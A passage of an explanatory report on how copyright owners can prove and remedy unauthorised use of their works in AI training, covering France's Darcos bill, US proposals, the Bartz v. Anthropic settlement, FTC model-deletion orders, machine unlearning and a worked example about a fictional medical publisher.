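The presumption would also apply to lawsuits already under way. The Senate had to state this expressly because French presumptions do not otherwise apply to pending cases. The Conseil d'Etat considers that owners could rely on the presumption for harm suffered in France, wherever the developer is based.

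### What counts as a sign, and what "likely" means

The Conseil d'Etat would accept any fact as a sign that data were used, and one sign is enough. Its examples are the system's answers, technical reports, scientific articles, the developer's public statements and facts that emerge in foreign lawsuits. A French author could thus use evidence from discovery in an American lawsuit.

Maurel, who steered the bill through the National Assembly's culture committee, gives more contentious examples. He thinks proof that a developer used pirate libraries should count, and so should memorised text. He would also let an owner rely on output "in the style of" an artist, such as the images imitating the Japanese studio Ghibli that spread in March 2025. This last example is weak because a model can pick up a style indirectly without having trained on the artist's works, as Jean Bodart, a deputy whose group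 supports the bill, objected in committee. A model can likewise pick up the style of a journal's case reports without having trained on them, because hundreds of journals share the same template.

French judges can already infer facts from circumstantial evidence if it is serious, precise and consistent. The bill would require only one sign that makes it likely that the data were used. Thevenot, a deputy from the centrist EPR group, called this threshold too low and proposed requiring a set of serious and consistent signs (*Amendement N°AC15*, 2026). Maurel replied that creators would then have to prove what the presumption is meant to help them establish, and the committee rejected the amendment.

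Nobody has put a number on "likely". The Conseil d'Etat reads the word as a reference to ordinary civil procedure, in which the judge weighs all the evidence from both sides and can order an expert report before deciding. A low threshold does more harm when innocent developers are less able to defend themselves. Suppose owners bring 1,000 disputes and the developer used the work in 300 of them. If owners must prove use and can do so in only 5 per cent of the true cases, they wrongly lose 285. A strict court might accept only signs that occur in 80 per cent of true cases and 10 per cent of the others, while a lenient court might accept resemblances that occur in 95 per cent of true cases and 60 per cent of the others.

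| Rule | Innocent developers that can rebut | Owners who wrongly lose on use | Developers that wrongly lose on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner must prove use | Not needed | 285 | 0 |
| Presumption, strict court | Half | 60 | 35 |
| Presumption, lenient court | Half | 15 | 210 |
| Presumption, strict court | Nine in ten | 60 | 7 |
| Presumption, lenient court | Nine in ten | 15 | 42 |

If only half of innocent developers can rebut a presumption that they used a work, a court that readily presumes use mainly punishes companies that did not use it. If nine in ten can, that court makes the fewest mistakes overall. These figures are invented, and they assume that a developer that did use the work can never rebut the presumption.

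### Can a developer prove that it did not use a work?

Opponents such as the lawyer Alexandre Rudoni, in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), argue that nobody can show that a given text went unused "among billions of parameters". He is right about parameters, since failing to extract a report from a model is weak evidence that the report was not in the training data, but a developer would search the training data instead. By the earlier estimate, one server could compare the fictional publisher's 60,000 phrases with 10 trillion tokens in about 11 hours. The developer would also only need to persuade a judge, not produce a mathematical proof. Maurel answers that a company is responsible for tracing what goes into its product, as in other industries. Béatrice Piron, another deputy who backs the bill, says that a register of training data would be enough.

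A register is enough only if it fully covers initial training, fine-tuning and users' uploads. The medical chatbot's maker may have no records of the initial training, which another company carried out. If the maker generated some of its fine-tuning data with a third company's model, that model might have been trained on the reports and repeated them. Rudoni also complains that the bill does not define the "use" it presumes. Since the sign can relate to deployment, a developer may also have to show that its software did not retrieve the report from the web.

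The register must also be genuine, which is harder to guarantee than supporters assume. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, showed how a developer could produce convincing records that it had never trained on an item when it had. They start from a training log like the transcript described earlier, which a checker tests by repeating some of the steps.

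The forgery works because each training step depends only on the average effect of a batch of documents. Suppose a model has a single weight, and four documents, one of them the disputed report, push it by 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The weight moves by their average, 0.4. Four other documents that push it by 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 would move it by the same amount, so the developer can enter them in the log instead. In a model with many weights the two batches will not match exactly, but the false batch only has to fall within the checker's tolerance. A checker has to tolerate small discrepancies because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips.

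Kong and colleagues built such records for image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images. They conclude that a developer can plausibly deny the result of a membership test even when it is correct. Forging the records may not be as easy for a large language model. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta and colleagues (2023) proved that some training steps earlier work had called forgeable cannot be forged if an exact match is required. They also found that small errors grew during training until the final models differed noticeably. An expert who repeats a whole fine-tuning run under the original conditions is therefore more likely to catch a forged log than one who checks each step separately.

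A training log is weak proof of non-use if the developer produces it only after someone sues. The log is much stronger evidence if the developer committed to the dataset before training, for instance by depositing a hash of it with a third party, as Choi and colleagues' scheme for verifiable training would allow. The developer could still have trained on data left out of the hash, but it could no longer choose convenient batches afterwards.

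The kind of evidence the owner has also matters. Nobody can bound the false positive rate of a membership score for a commercial model, so if the owner relies on one, the judge must weigh a doubtful test against a doubtful log. If the model recites 50 unpredictable tokens from a report that is missing from the log, the developer would have to point to another source for them, such as a review article that quotes the passage.

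Two amendments show what a more predictable defence might look like. *Amendement N° 48* (Kasbarian, 2026) would let developers rebut the presumption by any means, including technical, organisational or contractual evidence. This would help a firm that had bought all its data under licence. *Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have exempted developers from the presumption if they met the AI Act's transparency duties. The committee rejected that amendment. From an owner's point of view it had good reason to, because the public summary required by the EU does not list individual works.

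### Small developers and the fight in the Assembly

The French AI company Mistral has led the opposition. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, objects on grounds of technological sovereignty, competitiveness and defence, and would prefer a tax, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026), an automated summary of an article by the news site Next. A tax would pay creators without requiring proof of use, but it would not show owners whether a developer took their work or let them refuse. AFNUM, a trade body for the digital industry, wants the two sides to negotiate instead of suing. *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) reports that the industry warns of models leaving France but names none.

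Maurel replies that the bill sets no tariff and would push developers to sign licences before anyone sues. He recalls hearing similar warnings as a member of the European Parliament, during a debate on making streaming services invest in European works, yet Netflix stayed. Supporters also say they are targeting American and Chinese companies. Mistral has some reason to doubt this, since the committee heard that the publisher Nouveau Monde Éditions accuses the company of using more than 200 of its books.

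The objection is strongest for small firms and older models. A start-up that fine-tunes an open model can bring the original developer into the lawsuit, as the Conseil d'Etat notes, but that may mean pursuing a foreign company with far better lawyers. If the presumption applied to a pending case, a developer that deleted its files in 2023, when no French presumption existed, would have nothing to rebut it with. Maurel's answer, that developers should document their sources better, works only for future models.

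Opponents also predict a flood of lawsuits, and Rudoni foresees "copyright trolling", in which claimants sue in bulk to extract settlements. To support this, he quotes a phrase that would let resemblance alone between a work and an output trigger the presumption. The text that the Senate adopted does not contain that phrase, although Maurel's remarks about style also suggest that resemblance could be enough. Maurel thinks lawsuits are too expensive for most owners to bring lightly.

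The Senate adopted the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026, and the Assembly's culture committee approved it unchanged on 2 June. Maurel wanted the full Assembly to pass the same text, because any change would send it back to the Senate and risk missing the deadline set by the 2027 presidential election. The Assembly was due to debate the bill on 11 June but did not reach a vote. Deputies had filed more than 100 amendments, as Burnod (2026) reported in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*.

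The Darcos bill returned on 19 November, when the Socialist group set the day's agenda. According to Burnod's *PPL Darcos* (2026), the committee had adopted a compromise amendment the day before, so the Senate would have had to vote again in any case. Burnod writes that EPR deputies and then the far-right National Rally slowed the debate with further changes. Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) reports that time ran out before deputies could examine the bill. The presumption therefore has no legal force, and the Senate's unanimous vote is weak evidence of its chances in the Assembly.

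### Other ways to shift the burden

The European Parliament went further in a resolution of 10 March 2026, which Maurel quotes. It wants EU law to presume, under certain conditions, that a developer used a protected work if the developer has not been fully transparent. The presumption would cover training and retrieval, and would carry all the legal consequences of infringement. An owner would not need any sign that the developer had used the owner's work. This would give developers a strong reason to publish complete records, but it could also penalise a developer for secrecy about data that had nothing to do with the claimant. The resolution is not binding, and Maurel expects a change in EU law to take three to five years.

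The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch first introduced in the US Congress in 2024, would let copyright owners subpoena training records from AI developers. An owner would swear that it believes in good faith that a developer trained on its work, and a court clerk would then issue a subpoena for copies of the works used or for records that identify them with certainty. American copyright owners can already use a similar procedure to make an internet provider identify a suspected infringer. If an AI developer did not comply, the court would presume that the developer had copied the work. Courts could penalise requests made in bad faith.

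The subpoena rule largely avoids the complaint about proving a negative, because a developer would lose for withholding its records, not for failing to disprove use. The owner would need only a sincere belief that the data were used, whereas the French bill requires some indication of use. But a subpoena can produce only the records the developer kept, and a developer that submitted a falsified list would escape the presumption of use unless the owner could show that the list was false.

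California's AB 412, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required developers to document the registered works they knew they had trained on and to answer requests from owners. The state's existing law, AB 2013, requires only a general summary of training data. The Assembly passed AB 412 in 2025, but it stalled in the Senate that summer. Bills that do not pass by the end of California's two-year session lapse, and the 2025–26 session closed on 31 August 2026.

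The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, opposed AB 412 because developers have no reliable list to check their data against. The US Copyright Office's catalogue records titles and claimants, not the full text of each work, so software cannot match a scraped page with a registration. The group warned that large companies could afford to try, but start-ups and researchers could not. Supporters answer that creators cannot enforce their rights without knowing who used their work. The better reply is that owners asking about their own works can send the text. A developer that has kept its training data can search it for 20,000 supplied files without a national register.

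A related French proposal, Bothorel's *Amendement N°AC8*, would have limited the presumption to owners who had already opted out of text and data mining. Developers would have known in advance which works to avoid, but the amendment would have done little for owners whose files had leaked to other sites. The committee rejected this amendment too.

### The publisher's evidence under each rule

Suppose the fictional publisher has recovered long, distinctive passages from 12 reports with web search switched off. It has also found the small gap in loss between its published and unpublished reports, and its server logs show that one subscriber's account fetched 6,000 reports in one night.

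| Rule | What the publisher must bring | What it gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden of proof | Proof of use for each report | Probably a finding for the 12 reports | The other 19,988 depend on the developer's records |
| French bill | One sign that makes use likely | Presumed use of every report that the sign covers | The developer can rebut, or argue that the use was lawful |
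| European Parliament's proposal | Proof that the developer was not fully transparent | Presumed use of the collection | It is not law, and its conditions are undefined |
| TRAIN Act | A sworn belief in good faith | Records, or a presumption if the developer refuses | The records may be incomplete |
| AB 412 | Registered works and a request | The developer's answer | Unregistered reports fall outside it |

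Under the French bill, much would depend on whether the sign covers 12 reports or thousands. The publisher could estimate this by fine-tuning an open model on its whole collection and trying the same extraction. If it recovered passages from 40 of the 20,000 reports, or one in 500, then recovering 12 from the chatbot would suggest that the developer had trained on about 6,000. The publisher should then check whether the 12 are among the 6,000 that left its server that night. If the developer had used reports from across the collection, the chance of all 12 being in that group would be 0.3¹², or about one in two million. If all 12 are in it, that would be a strong sign that the developer used the downloaded reports, but almost no sign that it used the other 14,000.

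The gap in loss would be much weaker evidence on its own. A French judge might accept a technical report of the gap as making use likely, and a developer with good records could rebut it in a day. A developer without such records might lose even if the gap came from review articles that quoted the publisher's reports. The publisher should therefore present the gap as supporting evidence alongside the passages.

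To rebut the presumption, the chatbot's maker could give an expert its fine-tuning data and settings. If the expert found none of the reports in the data and could reproduce the chatbot's weights from them, the maker would have a good defence against the claim about fine-tuning, and the publisher would have to turn to the original model. If the maker had deleted the data and settings, the court would treat the 6,000 reports as used. The maker might then plead the text and data mining exception, but it would struggle to show that it had lawful access to files kept behind a login under terms that forbade training.

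Such a presumption would not help the publisher in its claim against the hospital whose account took the files, because that claim rests on the licence. It would not help the patient in Lyon either, because she owns no copyright in the report. A doctor who kept the copyright in a single report could use the TRAIN Act's subpoena without extracting any of the report's text from the model, but under the French bill the doctor would first have to find a sign that the report had been used.

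## What can be ordered once unauthorised use is shown

A data owner who proves use, or benefits from a presumption of it, must then choose which remedy to request. Remedies differ in what the developer can keep and in how easily others can check that the developer has complied.

| Remedy | How an outsider can check it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the source files | An expert searches the developer's storage and backups, or the owner accepts a signed certificate | The model, which works as before |
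| Deleting or retraining the model | An expert repeats the training without the data and compares the weights | Copies that other people have downloaded |
| Making the model forget | Attempts to bring the text back, and comparison with a retrained model | Possibly the text, in a form that is harder to reach |
| Blocking outputs | The prompts that used to produce the text | The text in the weights |
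| Payment | Accounts filed with the court | Everything |
| A licence | Inspection rights in the contract | Everything, now with permission |

### How the pirated books in Bartz v. Anthropic came to light

Three American authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books. Discovery showed that Anthropic's cofounder Ben Mann had downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million books from Library Genesis that June, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from another pirate collection, the Pirate Library Mirror. The same court's *Order on Class Certification* records that Anthropic's engineers had first compared the two collections to avoid downloading books they already had.

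Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books, for legal reasons. In 2024 it began buying millions of printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages, but it kept the pirated files.

The authors' lawyers relied on download records, catalogues, internal messages and testimony to establish all of this, and did not have to test a model. The evidence about training was less complete. Anthropic produced a spreadsheet showing which data had gone into which models, then took it back in April 2025. Judge William Alsup counted the gaps against Anthropic, because a defendant that pleads fair use has to prove it.

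### Acquisition and training as separate uses

In June 2025 Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users any of their text, and he noted that the case would be different if it had. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one and stayed inside the company. The pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic had kept books it had decided never to train on, and Alsup doubted that any later fair use could excuse downloading a pirated copy of a book that was on sale.

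This ruling greatly reduced what the authors had to prove, because an author whose book was in the pirated library had a claim even if no model was trained on it. Other judges may disagree. In Kadrey v. Meta, decided the same month, the judge treated the copying and the training as a single act, as Sidley notes, and Meta won.

If the developer's files show that it downloaded the fictional publisher's reports from a file-sharing site, the publisher could sue over the download and would not need the membership tests. If a hospital instead uploaded the reports to the developer's own service, the comparison with piracy would be much weaker.

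### From seven million files to 482,460 works

Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, but only for books from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic had downloaded those collections along with catalogues that listed titles, authors and ISBNs. He left out Books3, which had more incomplete files and less information about them, according to the law firm Benesch. He also refused to certify a class for the scanned books.

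The authors' expert, Ben Zhao, also proposed hashing several parts of a claimant's book and comparing the results with hashes of Anthropic's files. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) objected that claimants might each have to supply an electronic copy of their book. Hashes would also miss some matches, because two scans of the same book may contain different errors.

To qualify for the Anthropic settlement, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and a US copyright registration made within five years of publication. The registration also had to predate Anthropic's download or fall within three months of publication. The final list held 482,460 works, about 7 per cent of the number of files, partly because of duplicates but also because the registration rule excluded many books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes an author who lost the payment on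 three pirated books because her publisher had never registered them.

Both sides agreed, for the settlement only, that every listed work met the criteria, so claimants only had to prove ownership. Owners of books not on the list keep their right to sue. The fictional publisher's reports would not have qualified for the list even if Anthropic had downloaded all 20,000, because individual case reports have no ISBN.

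### What Anthropic had to destroy

The two sides settled in August 2025, before a trial on the pirated library. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate collections, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment. It must certify this in writing to the authors' lawyers. It may keep the scanned books, and any pirated files it has a legal duty to preserve. That exception could cover many files for now, because they are evidence in separate lawsuits brought by about 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement.

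The clause on destruction does not mention models. Alsup had assumed for the sake of argument that trained models held "compressed" copies of the books, and on that view the words "any copies" might have covered a model trained on the pirated files. Some authors asked for models to be deleted. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, rejected this as beyond the scope of the settlement. She also cited Anthropic's statement that neither collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. That statement does not cover Books3 or models that Anthropic built but never released, and the settlement does not provide for a technical test of whether the statement is true.

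The settlement does not license future training either. The authors gave up claims about Anthropic's copying and training up to 25 August 2025, but not claims about its models' outputs.

### The $1.5 billion

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) explains that a jury could have awarded between $200 and $150,000 for each work in the case against Anthropic. At $750, the usual minimum, damages for the 482,460 listed works would have been about $362 million. At the maximum they would have been about $72 billion, though a court would probably have reduced such an award. Anthropic could also have won outright, so the plaintiffs had reason to accept $1.5 billion, or $3,109 per work.

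Judge Martínez-Olguín gave the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million requested to $101.6 million, leaving about $1.378 billion after fees and costs. All of that goes to claimants, and owners had claimed 440,490 works by April, so they would receive about $3,127 per work before interest. The Association of American Publishers' *AAP Welcomes Court's Final Settlement Approval in Bartz v. Anthropic* gives a higher claims rate, 92.77 per cent, which would lower the payment to about $3,078. Where a publishing contract is still in force, author and publisher usually split the payment equally.

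Three law firms filed two appeals over fees in August, and a class member who objected to the settlement filed a late appeal. According to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026), the parties agreed in September that the settlement had taken effect unless a court lets a late appeal proceed, and they expected to make the first payments by 15 November. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, later gave the week of 23 November. The first payments cover about 70 per cent of each award, the same share of the settlement as Anthropic's first three instalments, which total $1.05 billion. The last $450 million is due by September 2027, or within 30 days of closing a stock market listing that raises at least $10 billion. Payments for works whose owners disagree about the split will be delayed.

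### The Federal Trade Commission's model deletion orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has made companies destroy models as well as data. It relies mainly on section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and on a separate law on children's data. It reasons that a company should not keep a product it built by misleading people.

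The FTC accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping photos after people had closed their accounts. The company had used faces from users' photos to develop recognition software that it sold to other businesses. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, the numerical descriptions it had made of users' faces without their consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos.

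WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. In 2022 it agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data it had collected from under-13s without parental consent, and destroy any algorithms derived from that data. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, accepted a five-year ban on such surveillance in 2023. It also had to delete the face images and anything developed from them, and tell the outside firms that had received the images to do the same.

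Later orders have applied the same remedy to other data. In 2024 the antivirus company Avast agreed to delete browsing records that it had passed to a subsidiary, along with the products and algorithms derived from them. The location data brokers X-Mode and Gravy Analytics accepted similar terms, though X-Mode could keep its products instead of deleting them if it obtained people's consent or made the data anonymous.

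The FTC verifies compliance mostly on paper. Everalbum and WW had to confirm deletion in sworn statements, and the agency can demand records, interview staff and seek penalties if a company breaks an order. These measures give companies a good reason to be honest, but they would not necessarily catch an engineer who kept a copy of the weights. An independent search would be better evidence of deletion. All these companies settled, so the cases did not test whether section 5 lets the FTC order a model's destruction over a company's objection.

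The FTC could act if the summarising service had promised hospitals not to train on their uploads and then trained on them, because breaking such a promise is deceptive. It does not enforce copyright, so it would not act simply because someone had trained on the fictional publisher's reports.

### Making a model forget

Machine unlearning aims to remove the effect of particular data without retraining the whole model. It succeeds if the resulting model behaves like one trained without the data. In one exact method, the developer splits the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it. Developers seldom build large language models this way, because 20 small models usually perform worse than one large one.

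Most methods for making a language model forget text are approximate. The developer adjusts the finished model's weights to raise its loss on the text it should forget, while keeping its loss low on other text so that it remains useful. Shi, Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on 7-billion-parameter models in *MUSE* (2024), using news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most of the methods reduced word-for-word copying, but only one did not leave clear signs of which texts the model had trained on. The methods also often made the model worse at other tasks.

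Those signs can appear because unlearning overshoots. Suppose the loss on the publisher's published reports was 0.05 lower than on its unreleased ones, and after unlearning it is 0.3 higher. A model trained on neither set should not have a much higher loss on the published reports. The publisher would have evidence that the developer had suppressed the reports, and therefore that it had used them.

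Text that a model no longer produces may still be recoverable. *Does Your LLM Truly Unlearn?* (Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with quantisation, the routine practice of storing weights less precisely to save memory. Unlearning often moves each weight only slightly, so rounding can erase the change. For example, 0.312 and 0.318 both round to 0.3. With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, and 83 per cent after quantisation to four bits per weight.

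Further training can also bring back unlearned text. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues trained an unlearned model on general encyclopaedia text about Harry Potter, and it again produced passages from the books word for word. Anyone who fine-tuned the medical chatbot on ordinary medical articles might accidentally make it reproduce the publisher's reports again. Deeb and Roger (2024) made models forget a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the others. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy. In both experiments the information had stayed in the weights.

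A more robust method copies the unlearned model's behaviour into a new or partly scrambled model, which does not inherit the old weights intact. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues found that this could make a model as resistant to recovery of the removed material as retraining on filtered data would, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. That saves less than most developers would want from unlearning.

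An expert checking whether a model has unlearned the disputed items should quantise it, fine-tune it on related text that excludes those items, and repeat the extraction after each step. Blocking outputs needs less testing because it isn't meant to remove the items from the model. A filter can stop known passages from reaching users, as the software around Claude did in Bartz. It misses reworded passages, and it doesn't help if anyone can run the model's weights without it.

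### When deletion is out of proportion

US copyright law lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies and of the articles used to make them, which might include a model that reproduces a protected text. The judge does not have to order destruction, and must weigh the hardship to each side before granting an injunction. European data protection authorities must also keep any order to erase a model proportionate.

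Suppose a developer spent $100 million training a general model on 3 trillion tokens. The publisher's 20 million tokens would be 0.0007 per cent of the training set, and their share of the cost would be $667. If the publisher could force a new training run, so could anyone else with a similar claim. The training set could hold 150,000 collections of that size, and a developer that lost one claim a month could never finish a model.

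One weakness of the argument is that it gives the most protection to the developers that copied the most. It also treats every token as equally valuable, when a few thousand expert case reports might matter more to a medical chatbot than millions of web pages. A judge can take a middle course by letting the developer keep the present model for a fixed period, provided it pays for its use and leaves the reports out of every later training run. Since developers replace their models often, this would cost little, and an inspection of the next training set could confirm that the reports were left out.

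If the developer used the reports to fine-tune a model, it still has the starting model, so it can delete the chatbot's weights, remove the reports and repeat the fine-tuning. If the computing costs $10,000 and medical testing another $150,000, a judge would find it much harder to call an order to do this excessive. An expert could also check that the developer had complied by repeating the run.

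Deletion works poorly once a developer has published the weights. A court can order the developer to stop offering the model, and a hosting site will often remove it on request, but neither step removes copies that people have already downloaded. Others may also have fine-tuned the model and published the result under another name. For a model with a million downloads, payment may be the only remedy that addresses most of the harm.

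### What the publisher could ask for

The publisher's lawyers might start with the Bartz figure of $3,109 per work. Suppose they can prove by extraction that 12 reports were used, and perhaps also prove the use of the 6,000 that one subscriber's account downloaded.

| Basis | 12 reports | 6,000 reports | All 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,109 per report | $37,000 | $18.7 million | $62.2 million |
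| The same rate per word, if a book has 100,000 words and a report 1,000 | $373 | $187,000 | $622,000 |
| $750 per report | $9,000 | $4.5 million | $15 million |
| The collection as one work | $200 to $150,000 | $200 to $150,000 | $200 to $150,000 |

The first row is the least realistic, because it applies the same award to a two-page report as to a whole book. The last row is a serious risk for the publisher, because US law counts all parts of a compilation as one work when it sets these fixed awards, and the developer would argue that the publisher sells a single database. The publisher could answer that each report has its own author and value. Fixed awards are also generally unavailable if the copying began before registration. The publisher would then have to prove its actual loss or the developer's profits.

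A market price might be easier to defend. If another developer would pay $400,000 to train on the whole collection, 6,000 reports would be worth about $120,000 at the same rate. The publisher could sell the chatbot's maker a licence for that sum and let the maker keep the model. Sidley advises that such a licence specify which versions of a model it covers and whether it extends to later fine-tuned ones. The licence should also ban publishing the weights. The publisher must also check that it has the right to sell the licence, since the doctors' contracts may not allow it and the patients consented, at most, to publication.

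Many publishers would prefer to have the reports out of the chatbot. In that case the publisher should ask the developer to:

- destroy the files and every copy, including cleaned and tokenised versions, and let an expert search its storage;
- withdraw the chatbot's present weights and repeat the fine-tuning without the reports, under the expert's supervision;
- block the recovered passages until the new version is ready;
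- pay for past use.

The new version should then no longer reproduce the 12 passages, but the expert's record of the repeated run is better proof. If the original model turns out to be the one trained on the reports, the publisher should take the payment and an undertaking to exclude them from the next model. It should accept unlearning only as a temporary measure, and only if the model still cannot reproduce the passages after quantisation and further training.
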